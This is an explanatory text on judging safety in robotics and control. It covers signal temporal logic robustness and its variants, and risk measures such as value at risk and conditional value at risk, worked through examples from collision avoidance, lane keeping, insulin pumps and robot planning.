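"Eventually" has a similar weakness, since its robustness depends only on the best moment. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that should become positive at some time within a window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a brief spike, and one becomes positive just before the deadline. All three have the same robustness because they reach the same peak, even though a slight delay would make the third one fail.

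Because the score depends on one moment, a program can report which moment that was, and an engineer who wants to understand a near miss can start there. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues add this moment to the language model's prompt, and in their tests the fullest prompt gave the best results on most of the systems.

Scoring a trajectory by its worst moment causes trouble for methods that improve a design by following a gradient, which is the set of slopes showing how a small change in each input would change the score. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) includes a proof that, under mild conditions on the predicates, a small change in a trajectory makes only a small change in its robustness. But the slopes can change abruptly where a different moment becomes the worst. Everywhere else, the slope is zero for every moment except the worst one. An optimiser that changes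 the worst moment of a planned route may therefore make the next-worst moment the new problem, and the gradient doesn't show this in advance.

### Repairs and what they give up

Researchers have proposed many variants of robustness to deal with these weaknesses. Most weaken the guarantee about disturbances, so they suit design and search better than judging a finished run.

**Smooth robustness** replaces each minimum and maximum with a formula that has no kinks. A common replacement for the maximum of $n$ values $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ is

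$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta z_i}$$

Every moment now has some influence on the score, and a larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true maximum, but the result is always too high, by up to $\ln(n)/\beta$. Suppose a robot must reach its goal at one of 100 moments and is 0.1 m short at all of them. The true robustness is −0.1. With $\beta = 10$, the smooth version gives −0.1 + 0.46 = +0.36, so a failure is scored as a pass by a wide margin. With $\beta = 100$, it gives −0.05, which has the right sign, but the function then bends almost as sharply as the original.

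*SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) points out that software that plans a route with gradients accepts the route when the smoothed value is at least zero, so the choice of smoothing affects which routes pass. *SparseMax-dSTL* uses a smooth function that never exceeds the true robustness, so every route accepted this way satisfies the specification. Any such lower bound can also reject routes that narrowly satisfy the specification. Applying "not" changes the sign of the value, which turns a lower bound into an upper bound. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) therefore rewrites the formula before smoothing so that "not" applies only to single predicates.

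**Averaged robustness** bases the score on more than one moment. In one version, the arithmetic-geometric mean, an "always" formula that fails at any moment gets the average of all its margins, with positive margins counted as zero. Over ten readings, the cut-in run then scores −8/10 = −0.8 and the tailgating run −16/10 = −1.6, so the tailgating run becomes the worse one. The sign is still correct, but the size no longer shows how large a disturbance would change the verdict. Long runs also dilute short violations, so the same cut-in would score −0.008 in a drive of 1,000 seconds. Fixing it would then barely improve the score an optimiser works from. *SparseMax-dSTL* aims to prevent this by keeping a minimum weight on the violating moments, however long the run.

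**Cumulative robustness** adds up margins over time. Suppose a robot has to come within 10 feet of its goal, and two robots both get within 4 feet, a margin of 6 feet. One stays there for one second and the other for 30. Ordinary robustness is 6 for both, while a sum over one-second steps gives 6 and 180, which rewards the robot that stays near its goal. But a robot that waits for 30 seconds with a margin of only 1 foot scores 30, five times as much as the one that came closer and left, so the designer has to decide whether a long stay with a small margin should score higher than a short stay with a large one.

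**Time robustness**, which Donzé and Maler introduced, measures how far events could shift in time without changing the verdict. Suppose two robots have 100 seconds to come within 10 feet of the goal, and both stop 4 feet from it. One crosses the 10-foot line after 40 seconds and the other after 98. Both have an ordinary robustness of 6 feet, but the first could cross up to 60 seconds later and still meet the deadline, while the second could cross only 2 seconds later. For a specification with a deadline, this is often the more useful margin. It doesn't measure distance, though, and it can jump when a signal crosses a threshold.

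Donzé and Maler also combine the two kinds of margin by calculating the time margin for each required margin in space. If the late robot crosses the 10-foot line after 98 seconds and comes within 5 feet after 99.5, it has 2 seconds to spare for the goal as written, but only half a second if the tester requires it to get 5 feet closer.

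## Why can two systems with the same average carry different risks?

Miss distance and robustness each give one number per run, so a tester ends up with thousands of numbers for each system. Most people start by averaging them, and many design methods also aim for the best average. In reinforcement learning, for example, a controller usually learns by trial and error to maximise its expected reward. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, warn that the resulting controllers may be poor choices if variation between runs can cause trouble.

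### Three systems that miss by 300 m

Suppose three collision avoidance systems each have a mean miss distance of 300 m, and a miss of less than 50 m counts as a failure.

The miss distances of systems A and B are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 50 m and 80 m respectively. With system C, the aircraft miss each other by 308.3 m in 36 out of 37 runs and collide in the other. A real system might behave a little like C if it controlled the aircraft very precisely except when a sensor dropped out.

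| System | Mean | Standard deviation | Failure probability | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 m | 50 m | 0.00003% | 0.3 |
| B | 300 m | 80 m | 0.09% | 890 |
| C | 300 m | 50 m | 2.7% | 27,000 |

(A normal distribution allows negative distances, which are impossible. They have a probability of about one in a billion for A and one in 11,000 for B, and the table counts them as direct hits.)

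B fails about 3,100 times as often as A, and C about 94,000 times as often.

### What the mean leaves out

In system C, each of the 36 safe runs is 8.3 m above the mean. These surpluses add up to 300 m, which exactly offsets the one collision, at 300 m below the mean. The average counts every metre equally, but a miss of 308 m is not noticeably safer than one of 300 m, while a drop from 300 m to 0 m turns a comfortable miss into a collision.

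A system that hits its target in nine runs out of ten and misses by 3,000 m in the tenth has a mean miss distance of 300 m, the same as a system that misses by 300 m every time. We can therefore guarantee almost nothing about a system's failures from the mean alone. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average.

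The comparison between A and B is less extreme and probably more typical. Both have normal distributions with the same mean, but the failure threshold is 5 standard deviations below the mean for A and only 3.1 for B. Because the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply, their failure rates differ by three orders of magnitude. To be as safe as A, B would need a mean of 450 m. If its designers raised the mean to 400 m, a report that gave only averages would make B look clearly better than A, although B would still fail about 20 times as often.

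### What the variance leaves out

Reporting the standard deviation as well as the mean is enough to separate A from B. It does nothing to separate A from C, because both have a standard deviation of 50 m. For C, the variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{37}(0 - 300)^2 + \tfrac{36}{37}(308.3 - 300)^2 \approx 2{,}432 + 68 = 2{,}500\ \text{m}^2$$

Nearly all of it comes from the collisions. A normal distribution with C's mean and standard deviation would give a failure probability of 3 in 10 million, but the true probability is 1 in 37. Ranking the systems by standard deviation also puts C ahead of B, although C fails 30 times as often.

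In practice, the analyst would have to estimate the standard deviation from test runs. In 20 runs of system C, there is a 58% chance of seeing no collision. If that happened, the analyst would have 20 identical misses of 308.3 m, with a standard deviation of zero, and would probably conclude that C was the best of the three.

The variance is also a flawed measure of risk because it counts unusually safe runs in the same way as unusually dangerous ones. The mirror image of C is a system that misses by 291.7 m in 36 runs out of 37 and by 600 m in the other. This system never fails, yet it has the same mean (300 m) and standard deviation (50 m) as A and C.

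This can lead to bad decisions when a designer penalises variance. A popular rule in robotics scores each controller by its mean cost plus a multiple of the variance, and picks the lowest score. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely disturbances, in which the multiple is 1:

| | Costs under the four disturbances | Mean | Variance | Mean plus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
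| First controller | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Second controller | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0.69 | 3.44 |

The rule picks the second controller, even though its cost is higher under one disturbance and never lower. It scores better only because its best-case cost is higher, which brings its costs closer together and reduces the variance. Replacing the variance with the standard deviation gives scores of 3.62 and 3.58, so the rule still picks the second controller.

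One fix is to penalize only results worse than the mean. The semi-deviation, which is widely used in finance, is calculated like the standard deviation except that every result better than the mean counts as zero deviation. Adding it to the mean gives 3.29 for the first controller and 3.39 for the second, so the first, which has lower costs, ranks better. The semi-deviation also distinguishes C (49 m) from its mirror image (8 m). But B has a semi-deviation of 57 m, so C still looks safer than B. The semi-deviation doesn't show whether bad results are frequent and mild or rare and catastrophic.

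### What do the mean and variance guarantee?

A quantity's mean and variance limit how often it can fall far below its mean, even when the shape of its distribution is unknown. Cantelli's inequality gives this limit.

Call the miss distance $X$, its mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortfall $Y = \mu - X$ then has a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. We want to know how often the shortfall can be $k$ or more. Pick any positive number $u$ and look at the ratio

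$$\frac{(Y+u)^2}{(k+u)^2}$$

In every run with a shortfall of at least $k$, this ratio is at least 1. In all other runs it is at least 0, because it is a square. Its average therefore can't be smaller than the share of runs with a shortfall of at least $k$:

$$P(Y \geq k) \leq \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y+u)^2]}{(k+u)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 + u^2}{(k+u)^2}$$

(Expanding the square on top gives $Y^2 + 2uY + u^2$. The middle term averages to zero because $Y$ does.) The inequality holds for every positive $u$, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is $u = \sigma^2/k$. This gives Cantelli's inequality:

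$$P(X \leq \mu - k) \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k^2}$$

A failure in our example is a shortfall of more than 250 m. With a standard deviation of 50 m, the limit is 2,500/(2,500 + 62,500), or 1 in 26.

| System | Actual failure probability | Most that the mean and variance allow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 26 |
| B | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| C | 1 in 37 | 1 in 26 |

The limit of 1 in 26 can't be lowered without further information, because a system that missed by just under 50 m once in 26 runs and by 310 m otherwise would have almost exactly this mean and variance. For direct hits, where the shortfall is 300 m, the inequality gives 2,500/(2,500 + 90,000), or 1 in 37, so no system with a mean of 300 m and a standard deviation of 50 m can hit more often than C.

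The guarantee is too weak for most safety purposes. With the mean still at 300 m, the standard deviation would have to be 25 cm to guarantee a failure probability of at most one in a million. Under a normal distribution, 53 m would be enough. A calculation such as "five standard deviations, so 3 in 10 million" therefore relies almost entirely on the assumed bell shape, and test data rarely include enough extreme runs to check that assumption in the tail. The inequality also needs the true mean and variance, not estimates from a sample. A tester who used the 20 collision-free runs of system C would estimate a standard deviation of zero and calculate an upper limit of zero on the probability of failure.

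### Four lane-keeping controllers

Artificial examples can exaggerate how much averages and failure rates disagree, so it helps to check systems that somebody has built. Lindemann and colleagues trained four neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested each 1,000 times on a double left turn at 20 km/h. The car started up to 1 m to either side of the intended path and up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) off the path's direction, and random noise disturbed the steering.

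Two of the networks learned to imitate an existing controller, and the other two learned a control barrier function from the same controller's driving. This function defines a set of safe states, and the steering has to keep the car inside that set. One network of each kind received full information about the car's state. The second imitation network received only part of that information, and the second barrier network had to use dashboard camera images to estimate the car's distance from the path.

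The specification required the car to always stay within 2.25 m of the path. A run's margin, or robustness, is 2.25 m minus the car's largest distance from the path.

| Controller | Mean margin (99% confidence interval) | Runs that met the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, full information | 0.25 to 0.61 m | 97.5% |
| Barrier, full information | 0.38 to 0.74 m | 86.3% |
| Barrier, camera | −0.36 to 0.00 m | 36.4% |
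| Imitation, partial information | −1.17 to −0.81 m | 0.5% |

Of the two controllers with full information, the barrier controller has the better estimated mean margin, about 0.56 m against 0.43 m for the imitation controller. However, it left the permitted band in 137 runs, compared with 25 for the imitation controller. Lindemann and colleagues attribute this to the barrier controller's long tail of bad runs. They prefer the imitation controller for this specification because it also did better on their estimates of value at risk and conditional value at risk, two measures of the worst outcomes.

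The confidence intervals of the two means overlap, so the experiment establishes neither that the barrier controller's true mean is better nor that the true means are equal. The intervals match those from Hoeffding's inequality, which are wide because the method assumes only that every margin lies in a known range, here 3.5 m. Applying the same method to the pass rates gives 92% to 100% for the imitation controller and 81% to 91% for the barrier controller. These intervals do not overlap, so there is strong evidence that the failure rates differ, even though the difference in means is uncertain.

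The means also depend on how the worst runs were scored. Lindemann and colleagues recorded every margin below −1.25 m as −1.25 m, so a car that ended up 10 m from the path counted the same as one that strayed 3.5 m. This limit can only raise a controller's mean, and it raises it most for a controller with many extreme failures.

The averages were even closer under a second specification. After the first 10 seconds, whenever the car was more than 1.25 m from the path, it had to get back within 1.25 m in the next 5 seconds and stay there for another 5. The estimated mean margins of the two controllers with full information differed by about 2 mm. But this time the barrier controller was safer, violating the specification in 26 runs while the imitation controller violated it in 297.

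The timing of the violations explains much of the pattern. The barrier controller stayed within 2.25 m after the first 10 seconds in all 1,000 runs, so all 137 of its violations happened while it was still correcting the bad starting position. All 25 of the imitation controller's bad runs included a violation after the first 10 seconds. An engineer who knew this might work on how the barrier controller handles the start instead of discarding the controller, an option they would not see from the mean or the overall pass rate.

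### Equal average glucose, fewer dangerous lows

Some people with type 1 diabetes wear a glucose sensor and a pump that adjusts their insulin automatically. The software and the pump are the system under test, and the body, meals and exercise are its environment. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over years. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low within an hour, and a severe low can cause seizures or unconsciousness.

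Average glucose is a poor guide to safety because both low and high levels are dangerous. Someone who spent half the day at 60 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), which is too low, and half at 258 mg/dL, which is too high, would have an unremarkable average of 159 mg/dL.

That was also the average in a trial of an insulin pump that stops delivery when it predicts low blood glucose. In *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children*, Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) had 103 people aged 6 to 72 use this pump for three weeks and an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor for another three, in random order.

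| | Consensus target | With automatic suspension | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose | | 159 mg/dL | 159 mg/dL |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | Under 4% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | Under 25% | 32% | 33% |

The average glucose was the same, but time below 70 mg/dL fell by 31%, or about 20 minutes a day. A rough calculation shows why the average barely changes. If the suspensions raised glucose from 60 to 80 mg/dL for 1.4% of the day, the mean would rise by 0.014 × 20, or about 0.3 mg/dL, which would be hard to detect, let alone recognise as an improvement.

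The 3.1% and 4.5% are averages over the participants. The medians were lower, at 2.6% and 3.2%, which suggests that a minority of participants had far more lows than the rest. Both medians met the 4% target. The trial recorded one severe low without automatic suspension and none with it, which is too few to show a difference.

The targets come from an international consensus. *What is Glycaemic Variability and which Pharmacological Treatment Options are Effective?* lists the general goals as more than 70% of the day between 70 and 180 mg/dL, less than 4% below 70, less than 1% below 54, less than 25% above 180 and less than 5% above 250. Each limit applies separately, so a patient can't make up for time at 50 mg/dL with extra time at 120.

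Glucose variability also has a target, a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of no more than 36%. *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)* (2022) cites evidence that the risk of low blood glucose in Chinese patients is already excessive when the coefficient is above 33%.

The variability target can't replace the limit on lows, because two patients with the same mean and variability can spend very different amounts of time below 70 mg/dL. A patient with a mean of 159 mg/dL and a coefficient of variation of 36% has a standard deviation of 57 mg/dL. That patient would spend 6% of the day below 70, well over the limit, if glucose followed a normal distribution, but 1.5% if it followed a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side.

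Low variability can also go with very poor control. *Continuous glucose monitoring assessment of metabolic control in east African children* reports that nine of the 13 patients with a coefficient of variation below 36% had a mean glucose between 315 and 418 mg/dL. Their glucose varied little because it stayed far too high. The 36% limit also allows a larger standard deviation when the mean is higher, about 130 mg/dL at a mean of 360 mg/dL.

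*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a more recent trial, chose its main outcome for each participant based on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. For participants above 8%, whose average was too high, the main outcome was the change in HbA1c. For those at 8% or below, it was time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, which automation cut by 4.8 percentage points, or about 70 minutes a day, compared with injections. This seems sensible because, once the average is acceptable, a doctor can learn little about safety from further changes in it.

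Time in range can also fail to reflect this kind of improvement. Washington State University's *New Tech for Managing Type 1 Diabetes is Effective for Older Adults* describes a trial in which 78 people aged 65 or over used three systems for 12 weeks each. Predictive suspension significantly reduced their time in dangerous lows compared with an ordinary pump. But their time in range hardly changed, at 67% against 66%, according to EMJ's *Automated Insulin Systems Safe and Effective for Older Adults*. A hybrid closed-loop system, which can also increase insulin automatically, reached 74%. Manufacturers have since replaced predictive-suspension systems with closed-loop ones in the USA.

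### When the mean is the right summary

Suppose a warehouse robot drops one parcel in 50, and each drop costs €20. The mean cost is €0.40 per parcel. Over 100,000 parcels, the owner can expect to pay €40,000, with a standard deviation of about €890 if the drops are independent. Good and bad days nearly cancel out, so the owner needs to know little besides the mean.

Suppose another robot never drops anything but has a one-in-a-million chance per parcel of an accident that costs €400,000. Its mean cost is also €0.40 per parcel. But over 100,000 parcels, the owner has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying at least €400,000. The mean bill for that many parcels is €40,000, an amount no owner will ever be charged. Majumdar and Pavone accept expected cost as a summary where the costs are known not to have a long tail, a condition only the first robot meets.

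The number of repetitions matters as much as the size of the loss. An insurer that covered 10,000 robots of the second kind would expect about 1,000 accidents a year, give or take 32, and could reasonably base its premium on the average. This assumes that the accidents are independent. If one faulty software update reached all 10,000 robots on the same night, the losses would occur together and the average would be of little help in setting the premium.

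It also depends on the €400,000 being the full cost. Miss distance fails this condition badly, because equal steps in metres are not equal steps in harm. A tester can still use a mean if the conversion to harm comes first. If each failure costs €10 million and every other run costs nothing, the three systems have very different mean costs:

| System | Cost at the mean miss distance | Mean cost per run |
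|---|---|---|
| A | €0 | €3 |
| B | €0 | €8,900 |
| C | €0 | €270,000 |

The middle column shows the cost of the average distance, which is zero for all three systems because 300 m is a safe distance. The last column shows the average cost of the individual runs, which differs between the systems.

Someone has to assign a cost to each outcome. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting a cost function until a robot behaves cautiously can turn into "cost function hacking", and that careless adjustments can make the robot behave irrationally. They propose stating costs in money, so that outsiders can at least see how much each outcome is assumed to be worth.

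With a true-or-false specification, we don't need to put a number on how bad each outcome is if we only want to know how often the system fails. If we score each failure as 1 and each success as 0, the mean score is the failure probability $p$. The variance is $p(1-p)$, so it adds no information once we know $p$.

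## Which numbers describe the worst outcomes?

The mean mostly reflects ordinary runs, and the failure probability doesn't depend on how badly the failed runs went. Banks, which have a similar problem with rare, large losses, use two numbers that describe only the bad end, or tail, of a distribution. Robotics researchers have adopted both.

### Value at risk

Value at risk is a quantile. Choose a share of runs $\alpha$, such as the worst 5%. The value at risk of a metric $X$ is then the level that only this share of runs falls beyond:

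$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{x : P(X \leq x) \geq \alpha\}$$

For a normal distribution, the 5% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The value at risk is therefore 218 m for system A, whose miss distances have a standard deviation of 50 m, and 168 m for system B, whose standard deviation is 80 m. System C collides in one run out of 37, or 2.7%, and otherwise misses by 308 m. Because collisions make up less than 5% of its runs, its value at risk is 308 m, and it looks like the best of the three.

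Value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond its quantile are. Majumdar and Pavone give an extreme example with costs, where higher is worse. The first option has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. With the cutoff set at the worst 30% of outcomes, the value at risk is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second. A robot that minimised value at risk would therefore choose the second option, despite its 20% chance of a ten-billion cost.

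Value at risk is closely related to the failure probability. If a system's value at risk at the 5% level is at least 50 m, then at most 5% of its runs miss by less than 50 m. Engineers call this kind of requirement a chance constraint. It is a reasonable way to limit how often bad outcomes happen, but it doesn't limit how bad the worst 5% of runs can be.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk is the average over the whole of the worst share:

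$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(X)\,du$$

The 50 smallest miss distances from 1,000 test runs are enough to estimate both numbers. The largest of these 50 is the value at risk at the 5% level, and their average is the conditional value at risk.

In system C, the worst 5% of runs consists of the 2.7% that collide and another 2.3% that miss by 308 m. The average is (2.7 × 0 + 2.3 × 308)/5, or about 142 m. (Many papers describe conditional value at risk as the average of all runs at or beyond the value at risk. Lindemann and colleagues state this only for continuous distributions, and C shows why. All of its runs are at or below 308 m, so that shortcut would return the ordinary mean of 300 m.)

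| System | VaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 5% | VaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 218 m | 197 m | 184 m | 167 m |
| B | 168 m | 135 m | 114 m | 87 m |
| C | 308 m | 142 m | 0 m | 0 m |

At the 5% level, conditional value at risk no longer ranks C first, but it still ranks C above B, even though C fails 30 times as often. At the 1% level, both measures rank the three systems in order of failure rate.

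Published figures may differ from these in sign and in how they state the level. Most papers apply the measures to costs, so their worst outcomes are the highest values. A miss distance is negated to make it a cost, so A's 197 m would appear as −197. For the worst 5%, Lindemann and colleagues write the level as 0.95, while Akella, Dixit and colleagues, in their 2024 review *Risk-Aware Robotics*, write it as 0.05 and use the same Greek letter. Here, the level is always the share of worst runs, which for distances and margins are those with the lowest values.

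### Choosing the level

The ranking of B and C reverses at a level of about 4.8%, even though neither system changes. At the 5% level, collisions make up just over half of C's tail, and harmless misses make up the rest. Lowering the level shrinks the tail and raises the share of collisions in it.

The dilution gets worse as failures get rarer. Suppose another system collides once in 1,000 runs and otherwise misses by 308 m. Collisions make up only a fiftieth of its worst 5% of runs, so its conditional value at risk at that level is 302 m. That is far better than A's 197 m, although this system fails more than 3,000 times as often as A. If one failure in 1,000 runs matters, the level should be 0.1% or lower, because the worst 5% consists mostly of runs without a failure. A lower level requires more testing, since only one run in 1,000 falls in the worst 0.1%.

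At a given level, a limit on conditional value at risk is stricter than the same limit on value at risk, since the average of the tail can't be better than its mildest run. System B misses by less than 50 m in 0.09% of runs. At the 0.1% level, its value at risk is 53 m, which just meets a 50 m requirement, but its conditional value at risk is about 31 m, which doesn't. A designer who only needs to limit the failure rate may find the stricter limit too cautious, but it makes more sense if a direct hit is much worse than a miss of 45 m.

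### Coherent measures of risk

There are many other ways to summarise a tail. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that any sensible measure should have, and called a measure "coherent" if it has all four.

Artzner and colleagues were writing about finance. To explain the properties for robots, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover whatever the robot's operation may cost. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. (Higher is therefore worse in this part.)

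- **Monotonicity.** If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- **Translation invariance.** A certain extra cost of €100, such as a permit, raises the deposit by exactly €100.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every cost doubles the deposit. Otherwise, the risk would depend on whether the agency counted in euros or cents.
- **Subadditivity.** The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because they are unlikely to have their worst days at the same time.

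Majumdar and Pavone add two properties. If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit must equal the sum of their separate deposits, since neither robot's costs offset the other's. Two robots with the same distribution of costs must have the same deposit.

They argue that a robot whose measure lacks some of these properties can behave unreasonably. Mean plus variance isn't monotone, which is why it picked the controller with the higher costs in their earlier example. (They also list it as failing translation invariance, but that seems to be a slip. A fixed extra cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.)

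Value at risk has every property except subadditivity. Suppose two robots each have a 4% chance per month of an accident that costs €10,000, and the accidents are independent. At the 5% level, the value at risk of each robot is zero because its chance of an accident is below 5%. But the chance that at least one robot has an accident is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the value at risk of the pair is €10,000.

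| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, worst 5% | €0 | €0 | €0 | €10,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | €8,000 | €8,000 | €16,000 | €10,320 |

An owner could therefore avoid the deposit by registering the robots separately. Splitting a mission into stages can get it through a safety test in the same way. If a mission has two stages that each fail independently in 4% of runs, both pass a limit of 5%, but the whole mission fails 7.8% of the time. Splitting gives no such advantage under conditional value at risk. Majumdar and Pavone note that international banking supervisors replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk in their 2014 guidelines on market risk.

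Every coherent measure equals the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions. For conditional value at risk at the 5% level, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the original does. In system C, the worst of these distributions raises the probability of a collision from 1/37 to 20/37, which lowers the mean miss distance to 17/37 × 308 m, the same 142 m as before. So 142 m is also the lowest the mean miss distance could be if the tester's model underestimates the chance of a collision by a factor of up to 20. This is probably the best argument for using conditional value at risk with simulators, where the probabilities are often guesses.

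Changing the set of distributions gives a different coherent measure, such as entropic value at risk, which Akella and colleagues describe. It limits how far the whole distribution may move instead of capping the weight on each outcome. At the 5% level, it gives about 178 m for A, 104 m for B and 27 m for C. This ranks the three correctly, which conditional value at risk fails to do at that level. Entropic value at risk is also more cautious and takes more computation.

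### What the axioms leave open

The expected cost and the worst case both have all six properties, so the axioms don't require a measure to emphasize the tail, though they do rule out some bad measures. Majumdar and Pavone show that the measures with all six properties are exactly the weighted averages of conditional value at risk at different levels. Someone still has to choose the weights. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning them from how people judge risk in the same situation, which would be a problem where people misjudge rare accidents.

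Positive homogeneity is questionable for large losses. An owner who can easily pay for a €10,000 accident may go bankrupt over one that costs a thousand times as much, and might reasonably want more than a thousand times the protection.

Subadditivity makes sense for costs that can be meaningfully added. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that it applies to low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid robot's torso upright while it looks at a target. The robot can't do one without the other, so it isn't clear what the separate risks would mean. Subadditivity is similarly doubtful for miss distances, because the sum of two miss distances isn't a useful quantity.

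Decisions made in stages cause a more practical problem. Suppose a robot's owner accepts a job only if the worst two-thirds of outcomes are within budget on average. Tomorrow is equally likely to be sunny or rainy. If it is sunny, the job will be €10 over budget, €10 under or €20 under, with equal probability. If it rains, the job will be exactly on budget.

On a sunny morning, the worst two of the three outcomes average zero, so the owner accepts. On a rainy morning, the owner also accepts. But on the evening before, the worst two-thirds of all outcomes are the €10 overrun and the rainy days, which average €2.50 over budget, so the owner refuses a job they would accept the next morning in any weather. The owner's rule lacks a property that Majumdar and Pavone, who give a similar example, call time consistency.

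Their remedy is to apply the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the last step. They admit that the result is hard to interpret. It can also be extremely cautious. If an accident requires a 5% event in each of two successive steps, its probability is 0.25%, yet the step-by-step version at the 5% level counts the accident's full severity, as if it were certain to happen.

### The delivery robot with uncertain obstacles

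Lindemann and colleagues applied both measures to their delivery robot, which must visit two regions while avoiding obstacles C and D. When the obstacles' positions were known, routes 3 to 6 all had a robustness of 0.25. The team then made the positions random, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 in each direction, which is large for obstacles 1 to 1.4 units wide. They drew 15,000 samples for each route and also calculated the value at risk directly on a grid of possible positions.

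| Route | VaR, worst 10% | VaR, worst 5% | VaR, worst 2.5% | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(The signs follow the convention used here, so higher is safer. The values at risk come from the grid. The conditional values are the estimates from the samples, without the allowance for sampling error that the team adds.)

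Route 3 is eliminated immediately. At the worst 10%, value at risk can't separate routes 4, 5 and 6. At the worst 5%, route 6 is ahead, and at 2.5% its lead is wide. Route 6's robustness hardly changes, which suggests that it stays far enough from the obstacles that their exact positions don't matter. Lindemann and colleagues put the separation slightly earlier, at the worst 7.5%, but that result comes from their allowance for sampling error. On the grid, all three routes still have a value of 0.25 at that level.

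Conditional value at risk separates route 6 from routes 4 and 5 even at the worst 10% of positions, because it averages over all of them, including the rarer and worse ones. The means separate the routes much less clearly, at roughly 0.24 for routes 4 and 5 and 0.25 for route 6.

The level at which the routes separate also depends on how uncertain the obstacles are. In an earlier version, *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022) used a smaller standard deviation of 0.35, and routes 4 to 6 looked alike until the worst 2.5% of outcomes. A tester comparing designs should therefore calculate the measures at several levels.

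The same measures help explain the choice between the two lane-keeping controllers that had full information in the CARLA simulator. The barrier controller had the better mean margin, but in its worst 15% of runs it averaged 29 cm outside the permitted band, while the imitation controller averaged 9 cm inside it in its own worst 15%. The guaranteed range around these estimates is wider than the whole range of possible margins.

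### Planning around the tail

So far, we have used these measures only to judge finished designs, but a robot can also use them to decide what to do. Suppose it can take a tunnel or a detour. The tunnel takes 60 seconds but traps the robot for 20 minutes in 3% of trips. The detour always takes 100 seconds.

| | Usual time | Mean | CVaR, worst 10% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 60 s | 94 s | 402 s | 1,200 s |
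| Detour | 100 s | 100 s | 100 s | 100 s |

A planner that minimises the mean takes the tunnel. One that minimises conditional value at risk takes the detour, which adds 6 seconds per trip on average but makes 97% of trips 40 seconds slower. The average increase seems small here, but the owner will mostly notice the 40-second delay.

Akella and colleagues describe a full-scale version built for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore tunnels and caves. The robot divides the ground into a grid and estimates a penalty for crossing each cell. Sensor noise and errors in the robot's estimated position make these penalties uncertain, so the software replaces each one with its conditional value at risk, which produces a risk map. It then searches the map for a route and plans the detailed motion so that the risk stays within a limit. If the robot is stuck because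 every route looks too dangerous, it can relax the risk level and try again.

In simulations on random maps, cautious settings led to longer routes with lower risk, and settings close to the mean led to shorter routes that more often crossed risky ground. The extra distance is a clear drawback, but the safety benefit is harder to judge because risk was measured with the planner's own score and not by how many robots fell or got stuck. The team also ran the system on wheeled and four-legged robots in the competition's final course. Those runs show that it is fast enough to use, but not how much safer it is than a planner based on means.

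The review also includes a case study of Cassie, a two-legged robot. Its controller plans with a simplified model of walking, so each step ends slightly away from the predicted place. Researchers measured these errors in simulation and added a safety filter that changes the length of the next step when the robot might leave the permitted area. In the simulations shown, the robot left the area with no filter and with a filter based on the expected error, but stayed inside with a filter based on conditional value at risk. The real robot then followed a winding path between boundaries. These demonstrations don't include failure rates that could be compared.

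Planners often use conditional value at risk for a computational reason as well. For costs, it can be written as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_z \left( z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - z,\, 0)\big] \right)$$

The planner can search for $z$ and the best action at the same time. If the robot's motion, costs and limits are all linear, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Limiting the failure probability directly generally makes the search much slower when the disturbances aren't normally distributed.

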